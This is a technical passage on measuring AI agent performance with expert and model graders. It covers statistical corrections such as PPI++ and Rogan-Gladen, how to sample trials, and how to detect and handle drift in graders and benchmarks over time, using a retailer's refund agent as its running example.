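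A correction can outperform the others and still be no more precise than the expert grades alone. Chen and colleagues also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, using human votes on 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan-Gladen. By the usual formula, the same 40 to 50 votes without a model grader would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had a J of between 0.14 and 0.46, which was too weak to add useful information.

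### How many expert grades the model grader replaces

The gain from PPI++ depends on the squared correlation between the two sets of verdicts:

ρ² = Cov(Y, M)² / [Var(Y)Var(M)] = 0.15² / (0.25 × 0.24) = 0.375

So the model grader's verdict accounts for 37.5% of the variation in the experts' verdicts. The variance of the PPI++ estimate splits accordingly:

variance = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(n + N)]

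Only more expert grades can reduce the first part. More trials with model grades reduce the second, which is already small.

Combined with the model grades, the retailer's 100 expert grades give as precise an estimate as 151 expert grades would alone. The 51 extra grades would have taken the experts eight and a half hours. With unlimited model grades, the 100 would be equivalent to 100 / (1 − 0.375) = 160. Running ten times as many trials would raise the figure only from 151 to 159, so the retailer has little statistical reason to run more.

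If the retailer wants a smaller margin of error, it has to pay for more expert time:

| Expert grades, out of 1,000 trials | Expert hours | 95% margin, experts alone | 95% margin, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 13.9 points | 11.1 points |
| 100 | 17 | 9.8 points | 8.0 points |
| 200 | 33 | 6.9 points | 5.8 points |
| 400 | 67 | 4.9 points | 4.3 points |

A margin of error of five points would require about 281 expert grades with PPI++ and 384 without it. These figures assume that the 1,000 trials are a sample of all the refund requests the agent might receive. If the retailer cared only about these 1,000 trials, the margins would be somewhat smaller.

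Dorner and colleagues prove a more general limit. If the grader is no more accurate at grading than the agent is at its task, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert grades needed by more than half, because the grader makes at least as many errors as the agent has failures. Suppose that an agent fails ten trials in 100 and the grader is wrong about ten. Even if the grader catches every failure and all of its errors are false fails, only half of the 20 trials it marks as failures are real failures. The squared correlation between the grader's and experts' grades is then 0.44, and adding the grader's scores to 100 expert grades gives at most the precision of 180 expert grades alone.

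This limit does not apply to the retailer yet, because its grader is right on 80% of trials and its agent succeeds on only half. If the agent improved to 90% and the grader's error rates stayed the same, the grader would be right on 88% of trials and the limit would apply. The squared correlation would fall to 0.24, and combining 100 expert grades with the model's grades would give an estimate only as precise as one from at most 132 expert grades alone. A grader may therefore become much less useful as the agent improves.

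Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings greater than a factor of two in their experiments on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and MT-Bench, a set of chat tasks. They found larger savings only when the best models of the time graded much weaker ones. Those models are now old, but the proof does not depend on them.

The same threshold applies to using Rogan-Gladen on a random sample. Even with unlimited model grades, it improves on the expert grades alone only if the squared correlation is above 0.5. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, that requires a J of at least 0.71. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on one set of human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None reached the threshold, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini passed it.

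### Which trials the experts should grade

The retailer drew its 100 trials completely at random. It could instead have sampled separately from the trials the model grader passed and those it failed, in proportion to their numbers (about 62 and 38), and then weighted the experts' pass rate in each group by the group's size. The expected standard error would be 0.041, the same as for PPI++, with no tuning factor to estimate.

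Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared this design with more elaborate ones on four datasets in which people had already judged every item. This let them hide the judgments, reveal only those each method selected, and measure the method's error. They divided the items into ten groups by the model grader's score and sampled each group in proportion to its size. Adding a correction similar to PPI++ reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores.

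Sending experts more of the trials that are difficult for the model grader may improve the estimate only slightly, or make it worse. For the retailer, the best possible split is about 68 passes and 32 fails, which would reduce the variance by less than 2%. Liu and colleagues found larger gains on some datasets, but on others the error increased because the grader was confident about items on which people's judgments varied.

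Adaptive methods go further and use the first expert grades to decide which trials to grade next. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) describes one that uses a language model's stated confidence as a guide. The evidence for them is mixed:

- On 19 question-answering systems, one adaptive method beat random selection within its own procedure for 18 systems. It beat proportional sampling by score for only four.
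- Liu and colleagues improved another method by limiting how far the early grades could change the plan. It reduced the pooled error for 17 of the 19 systems, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On datasets of human preferences, it helped in one of eight cases.
- According to *Who Drifted* (2026), Sfyraki and Wang proved that choosing uncertain items adaptively is no better than a fixed budget for estimating an average in large samples.

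Proportional sampling is therefore a sensible default for estimating an overall pass rate. Adaptive selection can help find failures to fix, but those trials need to be handled separately when calculating the score.

One way to correct for uneven selection is to record each trial's chance of being selected for expert grading and weight its grade by the inverse. If the experts graded all 50 of the most suspicious trials and a random 5% of the other 950, each grade in the second group would count 20 times as much as one in the first. Every trial needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot account for trials that had none. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, use such weights to rank models when earlier votes influence which models people compare next. They prove that some random sampling has to continue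 as long as the grader is imperfect.

Lee and colleagues suggest a different plan for Rogan-Gladen. After a small pilot, the experts grade more good trials or more bad ones, depending on which error rate contributes more uncertainty. For the retailer, the best mix would be about 60 bad trials and 40 good ones, but this would only reduce the standard error from 0.070 to 0.069. The plan is also hard to carry out, because nobody knows which trials are good until the experts have graded them.

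### Very small samples and uneven graders

With only 20 or 30 expert grades, the estimated error rates can be far from the true ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the error rates to a plausible range while fitting the pass rate. The range is a 75% credible interval from the expert-graded sample, so it narrows as the sample grows. For the retailer, it would keep specificity between roughly 0.62 and 0.76.

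This method adds a small bias but reduces random error. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that estimates separate error rates for different levels of grader confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. These are the best results, so the gains on a typical benchmark should be smaller.

A grader can also be accurate on some kinds of trial and useless on others. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, note that the gains from PPI++ are often small in practice, and attribute this to such unevenness. If a grader's verdicts tend to agree with the experts' on one kind of task and contradict them on another, the overall correlation can be zero, and PPI++ will give the grader no weight. Xu and Sun apply the correction only where the verdicts are informative.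 The retailer might use the model grader for tasks where a refund is due and rely on the experts alone for tasks where the agent should refuse one. With 100 expert grades, though, it would have little evidence for deciding where the model grader is informative.

If the retailer had two model graders, it could calculate the experts' pass rate for each of the four combinations of verdicts, as it did for one grader's passes and fails. It should not drop the weaker grader just because it is less accurate. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) found on four benchmarks that, after calibration against known answers, keeping every grader usually gave better probabilities than keeping only the most accurate few. The benefit for an average score could be smaller, because Li had dozens of graders and at least 175 labelled items for calibration, and measured the quality of probabilities for single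 items.

### Reusing a correction for another agent

If the retailer releases a new version of its agent, correcting the new scores with the old table of 100 trials would save 17 hours of expert time.

Lee and colleagues show when this is valid. Rogan-Gladen remains correct if the grader passes the same share of good work and fails the same share of bad work as before, even if the amount of good work has changed. PPI does not. If the new agent's true pass rate is 70%, the expected raw rate is 72%, and the three methods give:

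- Rogan-Gladen: (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.70
- PPI: 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62
- PPI++: 0.50 + 0.5625 × (0.72 − 0.60) = 0.57

PPI and PPI++ assume that the new trials come from the same population as the expert-graded ones, so their estimates are biased towards the old agent's pass rate.

The condition is hard to meet, because the grader's error rates may depend on the agent. Suppose the new version ends its conversations more confidently, and the grader now passes 95% of its good work and fails only 50% of its bad work. If the new version's true pass rate is 45%, the raw rate is 70%, and the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates gives 67%. The new version appears 17 points better than the old one, although it is five points worse. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or prompt type could affect a grader this way, and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such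 as short and long answers.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies what happens when the condition fails. If a correction takes its error rates from agent B and applies them to agent A, the bias in A's score is

[θ_A(q₁,A − q₁,B) − (1 − θ_A)(q₀,A − q₀,B)] / J_B

A mismatch between the two agents therefore causes more error when J is small. PPI++ does not avoid this problem, because it becomes the Rogan-Gladen estimator when Fiedler adapts it to share error rates between agents.

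In Fiedler's simulation, two agents differed by five points in true accuracy, and the grader's J was 0.3 for one and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the other. The shared correction became more biased as the difference in J grew, and at a difference of 0.3 the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. PPI++ with separate expert grades for each agent stayed close to the correct coverage throughout.

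#### A reversed comparison

Fiedler then tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, using the answer key in place of experts. Two graders read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without seeing their final answers. Gemma's true lead in biology was 4.8 points. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Grader: Mistral Large | Grader: Gemma 4 31B |
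|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so the raw scores ranked the wrong model higher. The shared correction divided the raw gap of −12.7 points by Qwen's J of 0.38, which more than doubled the error. With the same total number of labels as the shared correction, PPI++ ranked the right model higher, but it overestimated the lead, and one of its two intervals missed the true value.

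Some of the apparent errors may arise because the graders and the answer key assess different things. The graders had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the answer key records only whether the final choice was right, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct choice.

In law, the raw comparison was right by luck. Mistral Large gave Gemma 72% and Qwen 70%, when their true scores were 33% and 31%. Both grades were more than twice the true scores, but the errors were almost equal, so the gap between the models was correct.

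#### Two diagnostics

Fiedler recommends checking the grader's J for each agent and the difference between those values, ΔJ, before trusting a corrected comparison. Both need confidence intervals. If J is low, any corrected estimate may be unstable. If the interval for ΔJ excludes zero, the agents should not share a correction.

In biology, both figures clearly indicated a problem. J for Gemma was only 0.09 with one grader and 0.18 with the other, and ΔJ was −0.29 and −0.35, with intervals well below zero. But the check can miss a serious problem. In mathematics, J was moderate and the intervals for ΔJ included zero. The models were practically equal, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one grader and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both deficits excluded a tie. Fiedler therefore treats the figures as warning signs, and a reassuring result does not prove that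 sharing the correction is safe.

The check can fail for two reasons. First, it needs a lot of data. With 100 expert grades for each agent, the margin of error on ΔJ is about 0.22, so the retailer could easily miss a difference large enough to reverse a close comparison. Second, ΔJ can be zero even when the error rates differ. If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one agent, and 0.8 for both on another, J is 0.6 for both agents. If the second agent's true pass rate is 50%, correcting its score with the first agent's error rates would give 33%.

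Fiedler's engineering results show the same weakness. Mistral Large marked 80% of Qwen's wrong answers as wrong, but only 64% of Gemma's. The interval for ΔJ included zero, yet the shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. The interval for the difference in specificity excluded zero, so it is better to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, in addition to ΔJ.

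Lee and colleagues agree with Fiedler about the mathematics but differ on how much they expect the error rates to vary between agents. The only way to find out is to collect expert grades for each agent, which uses up most of the saving. The retailer should therefore have experts grade a fresh sample for every agent it compares and apply PPI++ to each. With 100 grades per agent, the margin of error on the difference between two agents is about 11 points if the samples are independent. It will usually be smaller if the experts grade both agents on the same tasks and the calculation pairs the grades by task.

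### Assumptions and how a breach shows

| Assumption | How it can fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| The experts graded a random sample | Experts skip long conversations, or someone adds suspicious trials | The model grader's pass rate differs between the sample and the other trials by more than chance allows |
| The experts' verdicts are the standard | The experts are too lenient or too strict | They misjudge known-good trials or trials with planted faults |
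| The model grader works the same way on both sets | Someone edits its prompt halfway through, or tunes the prompt on the 100 sampled trials | It makes more errors on newly graded trials than the table predicts |
| The trials are independent | The agent attempts each task several times | The standard error rises when the calculation keeps each task's attempts together |

The retailer's sample meets the first check. The model grader passed 60% of the sampled trials and 62% of the others, and chance alone could produce a difference of about ten points. The sample may still not be random, because the experts might have skipped trials that are difficult in a way the model grader doesn't detect.

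No correction can reveal a fault in the experts' standard. If the experts pass 10% of bad work and never fail good work, a measured pass rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of 44%. PPI++ would estimate the measured rate very precisely, but it would not correct this error. The retailer's only protection against it is the hidden duplicates and known cases in the experts' workload.

The retailer ran each task once, so it can treat its trials as independent. Many benchmarks run each task several times, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In Im's study, which repeated 90 tasks many times, this correlation made the interval for the agreement rate about three times as wide as it would be for independent trials.

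When the agent attempts each task more than once, the retailer should sample whole tasks and have the experts grade every attempt at them. It can then calculate the standard error with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the estimate each time. The bootstrap should keep all of a task's attempts together and resample the expert-graded tasks separately from the others, so that the standard error includes the uncertainty from both sets of grades.

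## Detecting changes in the graders over time

Six months after the first benchmark run, the retailer wants to know whether a new version of its agent handles refunds better than the old one. By then, the model grader may run on a newer model, the database check may depend on software that has changed, and some of the experts may have left. All three kinds of grader can drift, meaning that the way they score the same work changes over time. The retailer can't tell from the scores alone whether the agent or a grader has changed.

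### Tests and environments that age

A code grader's rules stay the same, but the software and websites around it change. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 found faults in 28 tasks, about a third of the benchmark. In 43% of these, something outside the task, such as a software package, a public interface or a web page, had changed since the task's release. The maintainers removed the outside dependency where they could and otherwise pinned it to one version. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a SWE-bench Verified task whose tests request a w3.org page that now blocks access, so a correct patch may fail for a reason unrelated to its code.

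This kind of drift does not always matter much. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, repeated 1,929 stored evaluations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that improves itself by producing new versions. Rebuilding the software environments changed only 16 verdicts (0.83%), and the same version of the agent still ranked first. It had solved 100 tasks and the runner-up 87, so a few changed verdicts were unlikely to reverse their order. They would be more likely to do so if one or two tasks separated the agents.

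Pinning can also cause false fails. Ding and colleagues tested an offline grader that had only the software packages the reference solution needs. It rejected six of 15 patches that the normal grader accepts, and all six passed once the packages they needed were available. The researchers picked tasks where this was likely, so the usual rate should be much lower. Even so, a builder who pins a grader's dependencies should retest the grader with several valid solutions.

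### New versions of a model grader

A model grader changes when the builder edits its prompt, moves to a newer model or alters the program that reads its replies. It may also change because the provider updates the model without announcing it.

Replacing a grader with a newer release may not make it more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the responses fixed and changed only the grader. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model tested to the next size up raised accuracy on one dataset from 46% to 62%, but accuracy never changed by a statistically significant amount between successive releases of MiniMax M2. Individual verdicts can change even when accuracy stays the same, because two graders that are each right on 85% of trials can disagree on up to 30% of them.

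The program that reads the replies can also change scores. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, two models debated which of two responses, A or B, was better. If the program could not read a model's first answer, it recorded a vote for A. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points from the first round to the last, but the researchers had not stored the raw replies, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from unreadable answers.

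### Experts who change their standards

Experts can change their standards within a single session. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine practitioners using a tool that turns people's grades into automatic checks. The practitioners graded a language model's attempts to extract names and other entities from tweets. Two at first rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Several wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of failure, and some changed earlier grades. One, however, twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with previous ones.

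Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift and concluded that people cannot fully define their criteria before seeing the outputs. This is a reason for the retailer to have the experts grade a practice batch and settle the wording before they grade the trials that count.

In a later study, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds included the same human-written idea, and the participants did not know it would return. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings of AI-generated ideas rose by 0.29 points, which could have been mistaken for an improvement in the ideas, since a system tuned on the first-round ratings had chosen those in the second round. Zhang, Wang and Chen then subtracted each participant's change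 on the repeated idea, which turned the gain into a loss of 0.16 points.

Neither the rise for the repeated idea nor the final loss was statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence that the experts became more lenient as a group. It is better evidence that individual ratings are unstable, because the intraclass correlation between a person's two ratings of the same idea was only 0.59, and it would be 1 if the ratings were identical. One repeated item per person is also a noisy basis for a correction.

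Hidden repeats work best alongside a comparison of grades by date. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, had two annotators label examples that included 80 hidden repeats. One of them kept the same label on 67 repeats and changed only two to "annoying". Yet for one group of recent papers, that annotator labelled 5.6% of examples "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on different days. The examples came in random order, so the change should have affected all groups of papers about equally. The retailer can get the same protection by mixing the old and new agents' trials at random in the same grading sessions.

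### Experts who join or leave

A change of staff can hide a real improvement. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. One reviewer scored recordings in every batch from March to August 2026. A second joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower on average. The average score of a batch is therefore

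average score = agent's quality + Σ (reviewer's share of the batch × reviewer's leniency)

with leniency measured relative to the first reviewer. On 10 August, the stricter reviewer scored 43% of the batch, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations. Since 9 May, the raw average had risen by only 0.13, while the scores adjusted for reviewers had risen by 0.48.

Zhang and Esposito could make this adjustment because the two reviewers overlapped in nine batches. A single adjustment for the whole rubric would have been wrong, because the second reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations stricter on response delays but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and having at least one person who reviews in all the batches. Overlap cannot reveal a drift that all the reviewers share, but the retailer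 can look for one by including old trials among its hidden duplicates.

The same reasoning applies to model graders. Zhang and Esposito write that "a judge version is a rater", so two versions need to grade some of the same work before anyone compares their scores.

### Checking a new grader on an anchor set

An anchor set is a collection of fixed outputs with fixed expert grades. The retailer starts with its 100 expert-graded trials and adds another 100 random ones, which takes the experts 17 more hours. Before replacing its model grader, it runs both versions on all 200:

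| | New grader: pass | New grader: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader: pass | 112 | 8 |
| Old grader: fail | 20 | 60 |

The new grader turns 20 fails into passes and eight passes into fails, so the pass rate rises from 60% to 66%. McNemar's test shows whether this could be random variation. It ignores the 172 unchanged verdicts and compares the two kinds of change, which would be equally common on average if the graders were equally lenient:

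z = (20 − 8) / √(20 + 8) = 2.27

A difference this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The new grader is probably more lenient, by an estimated 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 11.

Now suppose the old agent scored 62% with the old grader and the new agent scores 69% with the new one. The change of grader could explain six of the seven points. The remaining one-point difference has a margin of error of nearly seven points, so the rise does not yet show whether the new agent is better.

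The retailer should run the new grader on the old agent's 1,000 stored transcripts and compare the two agents' scores from the same grader. Subtracting six points from every new score would work poorly, because the shift depends on the mix of trials that the old grader would pass and fail. The new grader passed 25% of the trials that the old one had failed, and failed 7% of those it had passed. If the old grader passed 90% of an agent's trials, the same rates would lower that agent's score by about 3.5 points. The experts still need to grade a sample of each agent's work, in case the new grader treats the agents differently.

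The anchors' expert grades show whether the new grader is more accurate or only more lenient. If the experts had passed nine of the 20 newly passed trials and failed five of the eight newly failed ones, each grader would be right on 14 of the 28 changed verdicts, so the retailer's grading would be no more accurate than before. If the experts had passed 17 of the 20, the pass rate would have risen mostly because the new grader corrected the old grader's mistakes.

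Two hundred anchors are enough to detect a large shift but too few to measure a small one. If two graders differ on 14% of verdicts, as they do here, the retailer would need about 600 anchors to estimate the shift to within three percentage points.

### Detecting changes that nobody announced

The retailer knows when it replaces its own grader, but it may not know when a provider updates the model. This matters most if the retailer also grades live conversations every day. When the average falls, either the agent has become worse or the grader has become stricter. *Who Drifted* describes a way to tell which:

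1. Before monitoring starts, people grade a fixed set of anchors. The model grader scores the same anchors, and its average difference from the human grades becomes the baseline.
2. During monitoring, the current grader scores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, such as after every fifth live item.
3. One test accumulates evidence that the grader's difference from the human grades has moved away from the baseline.
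4. Another test accumulates evidence that the scores on live work have fallen.
5. A rule uses the timing of the two alarms to attribute the change to the grader or to the system.

#### The accumulating test

The test on the anchors works like a series of bets that the grader has changed. Let g be the difference between the grader's score and the human grade, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let q be its baseline average. To test for greater leniency, the running total starts at 1, and each anchor multiplies it by

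1 + λ(g − q)

The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier anchors. If the grader has not changed, g equals q on average, so the expected multiplier is 1 and the total does not grow on average. In that case, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts and however often anyone checks it.

If the grader has become more lenient, the total tends to grow. If q is 0.50, g is always 0.55 and λ is 1, each anchor raises the total by 5%, and it passes 100 after 95 anchors. Real differences vary from anchor to anchor, which can slow detection.

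A grader that scores five criteria needs ten of these tests, because it could become more lenient or stricter on each criterion. With an alarm threshold of 100 for each test, the chance that any of them ever raises a false alarm is at most 10%.

#### The attribution rule

A change in the agent cannot affect the anchors, which are old outputs. A change in the grader can affect both the anchors and the live scores, and the alarm for the live scores may come first. The rule therefore includes a guard window, a number of items for which it waits after that alarm:

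| Alarms | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Neither test | No change |
| Live scores only, or anchors after the window has ended | System |
| Anchors only, or anchors before the window has ended | Grader |

If the agent and the grader both change, the rule by design attributes the alarm to the grader, because nobody can trust the live scores until someone has checked the grader. So when the rule attributes an alarm to the grader, the agent may also have changed.

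#### Results

The experiments in *Who Drifted* used streams of 1,200 items, with any change coming after the first 300, and ran each condition 60 times. In the main setup, the grader scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader of an assistant's answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 items. On a second dataset of text summaries, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. With 50 anchors, scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in four of 60 runs on each dataset.

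The method never attributed this version change to the system, but that was partly guaranteed because the new grader was more lenient and the test on live scores reacts only to falls. A stricter grading prompt was a harder case, because it lowers live scores just as a worse agent would. With a guard window of 300 items, the method correctly attributed 110 of 120 runs to the grader and the other ten to the system. In half of these runs the system had also become worse, and the rule counts "grader" as the correct answer there. Shortening the window to 50 items raised wrong attributions to 29.

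A more familiar approach is to repeat an ordinary z-test at the 5% level each time a new anchor score arrives. This raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the accumulating test. The 5% error rate applies only to a single test. Even 20 independent tests would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

The method is worse at detecting real falls in the quality of the assistant's answers, correctly identifying only 41 of 60 in the main setup. It also pools anchors from all topics, so it could miss a grader change that affects only one kind of task.

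If the retailer runs its benchmark only a few times a year, one planned McNemar test each time is enough. The accumulating test is worth the extra work for daily monitoring.

### Three ways a new version can differ

An alarm shows that a grader has changed but not how. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, represent a model grader's score as

score = g(w · z + b)

where z is a list of the grader's assessments on separate criteria, w is the weight it gives to each, b is its general leniency, and g converts the result into a score on the scale. (This g is unrelated to the one in the accumulating test.) A new version can change any of these:

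| What changes | Effect on scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency, b | All the scores shift in the same direction, and the order of the work stays the same | Use the anchors to convert between the old and new scales |
| Weights, w | Some pieces of work swap places | Grade the old work again, or keep the old version |
| Conversion, g | Different pieces of work get the same score | Do not use the new version |

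A formula that converts old scores to new ones cannot correct for a change in how a grader ranks work, because two pieces of work with the same old score may have different new scores. Conversion also fails if nearly all the work gets the same score, because the scores then barely distinguish one piece of work from another.

Zhang and Yang tested three version changes on 348 machine-learning research proposals. Of these, 48 were anchors (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary). The other 300 formed the wider pool, although the Qwen and Gemma pool figures come from only 220 of them. Shifts are in standard deviations.

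| New version | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Share of the top 30% that changed | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

These results contradict the common assumption that newer graders are stricter. Some of the turnover in the top 30% is random, because even without a version change, a grader changes its selection when it scores the same proposals twice. Changing the version added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

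Qwen mainly shifted in leniency, while Gemma also changed how it ordered the pool. The new version of Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. This may well be an improvement, because the gap between its scores for clean and flawed anchors grew from 1.00 to 3.92 standard deviations. The retailer would want a grader that separates them this clearly, but it could not compare the new scores with the old ones.

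Mistral's new version gave 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal and listed more defects in flawed anchors than in clean ones, so only the final step of turning its assessment into a score had failed. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the variation in scores. The new version still distinguished stronger work from weaker work when it graded code, so a check in one field may not apply to another.

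#### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang recommend checking a new version on anchors from the relevant field before using it. The audit takes about 200 calls to the grader and asks three questions in order:

1. Does more than half of the work get the same score, or do the clean and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations? If so, do not use the new version.
2. Do the two versions' rankings agree less with each other than each version's rankings do when it grades the same work twice? If so, grade the old work again or keep the old version.
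3. Do the two versions fall on opposite sides of the pass mark for more than 10% of the work? If so, convert the scores.

The researchers chose these thresholds by convention after seeing much of the data, then kept them unchanged while testing two new pairs of models. When the grader changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the anchors indicated that the new grader was stricter and that its scores needed converting. A larger set of proposals confirmed this. Conversion reduced disagreement about the pass mark from 33% to 19%, which is still high. The audit also recommended conversion for a pair of DeepSeek models, but the researchers did not check that result on a larger set.

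The second question may apply more often than the three categories suggest. In the wider pool, all three version changes, including Qwen's, altered the ranking more than repeated grading did. A formula fitted to the whole pool accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved. A builder who has stored the old work should therefore grade it again, even when the new version seems to differ mainly in leniency.

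Zhang and Yang warn that constructed anchors can overstate a shift. Gemma's shift was 0.30 on the anchors but only 0.11, and not statistically significant, on the pool. Anchors can also understate a shift, as when GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on the larger set. When a version is stricter on weak work and more lenient on strong work, the average shift depends on the anchors' mix of weak and strong work. The retailer should estimate shifts from randomly chosen trials, and use trials with planted faults only to check that the grader still catches those faults.

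### A maintenance routine

The retailer can prevent some drift and make the rest measurable with five habits.

A benchmark should first fix every grader version it can and record the rest. For the model grader, the record should include the dated model version, the full prompt, the sampling settings and the rule for unreadable replies. For the code grader, it should include the software environment and all the packages. For the experts, it should cover who graded which trial, when, and under which wording of the criteria. Fixing the model name is not enough because, as Zhang and Esposito point out, a provider can change the model behind it.

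The second is to store the agent's outputs as well as the scores. The retailer needs the transcript and final database for every trial, along with each grader's raw reply. Without them, it could not run a new grader on old work or discover that a change in score came from the program that reads the graders' replies.

The third is to grade old outputs again whenever a grader changes. A new model grader should grade the 200 anchors first, then all the stored trials in the comparison. A changed code grader should grade the reference solutions, the known failures and the stored final databases. New experts should grade some trials that earlier experts graded, without seeing the earlier verdicts.

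A score corrected with expert grades is easier to keep tracking than a raw one when the model grader changes, because it has the same meaning whichever model supplied the other grades. The experts' 100 grades remain valid, so the retailer only has to run the new grader on the 1,000 stored trials and repeat the calculation.

The fourth habit is to replace anchors that have leaked or become stale. An anchor has leaked if someone has used it to tune the grader's prompt, or if it may be in the grading model's training data. As with the expert-graded sample, the sign of a leak is that the grader makes more errors on newly graded trials than on the anchors. An anchor is stale if its expert grade no longer matches the current standard. If the retailer shortened its refund period from 30 days to 14, some of the expert grades would become wrong, and a grader that applied the new policy correctly would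 appear to have drifted. Replacing about a quarter of the anchors at a time leaves enough old ones to compare with earlier results.

Benchmarks that rely on live websites need the same care with their tasks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a test of web research, plans regular manual checks of 23 web addresses and 20 tasks. It will record every change to a task or grader as a new version and archive the old one. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) promises to replace outdated tasks with new ones of similar complexity. Similar tasks are rarely equally difficult, so a benchmark that replaces some should also report scores on the tasks both versions share.

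The last habit is to start a new series of scores when the old and new results cannot be linked. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a report on computer-use agents, did this after refreshing 270 tasks in a web benchmark and changing how its grader treated agents that stopped to ask for missing information. It named the revised benchmark WebTailBench v1.5, so readers can see that the new scores should not be compared with the old ones.

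| Change at the retailer | What to do | Same series? |
|---|---|---|
| New model grader | Grade all the stored trials again | Yes, with the old scores replaced |
| Fault in the database check | Fix it and check the stored databases again | Yes, with the old scores replaced |
| New experts | Have old and new experts grade some of the same trials | Yes, if their standards match or the retailer can adjust for the difference |
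| New refund policy | Rewrite the affected tasks and grade the anchors again | No |
| Missing transcripts for the old agent | Run the old agent again if it is still available | Only if it can be run again |

After a policy change, regrading the old transcripts would be unfair because the old agent was following different rules. If that agent still works, the retailer can run it on the revised tasks alongside the new agent. The new series then starts with two comparable scores.
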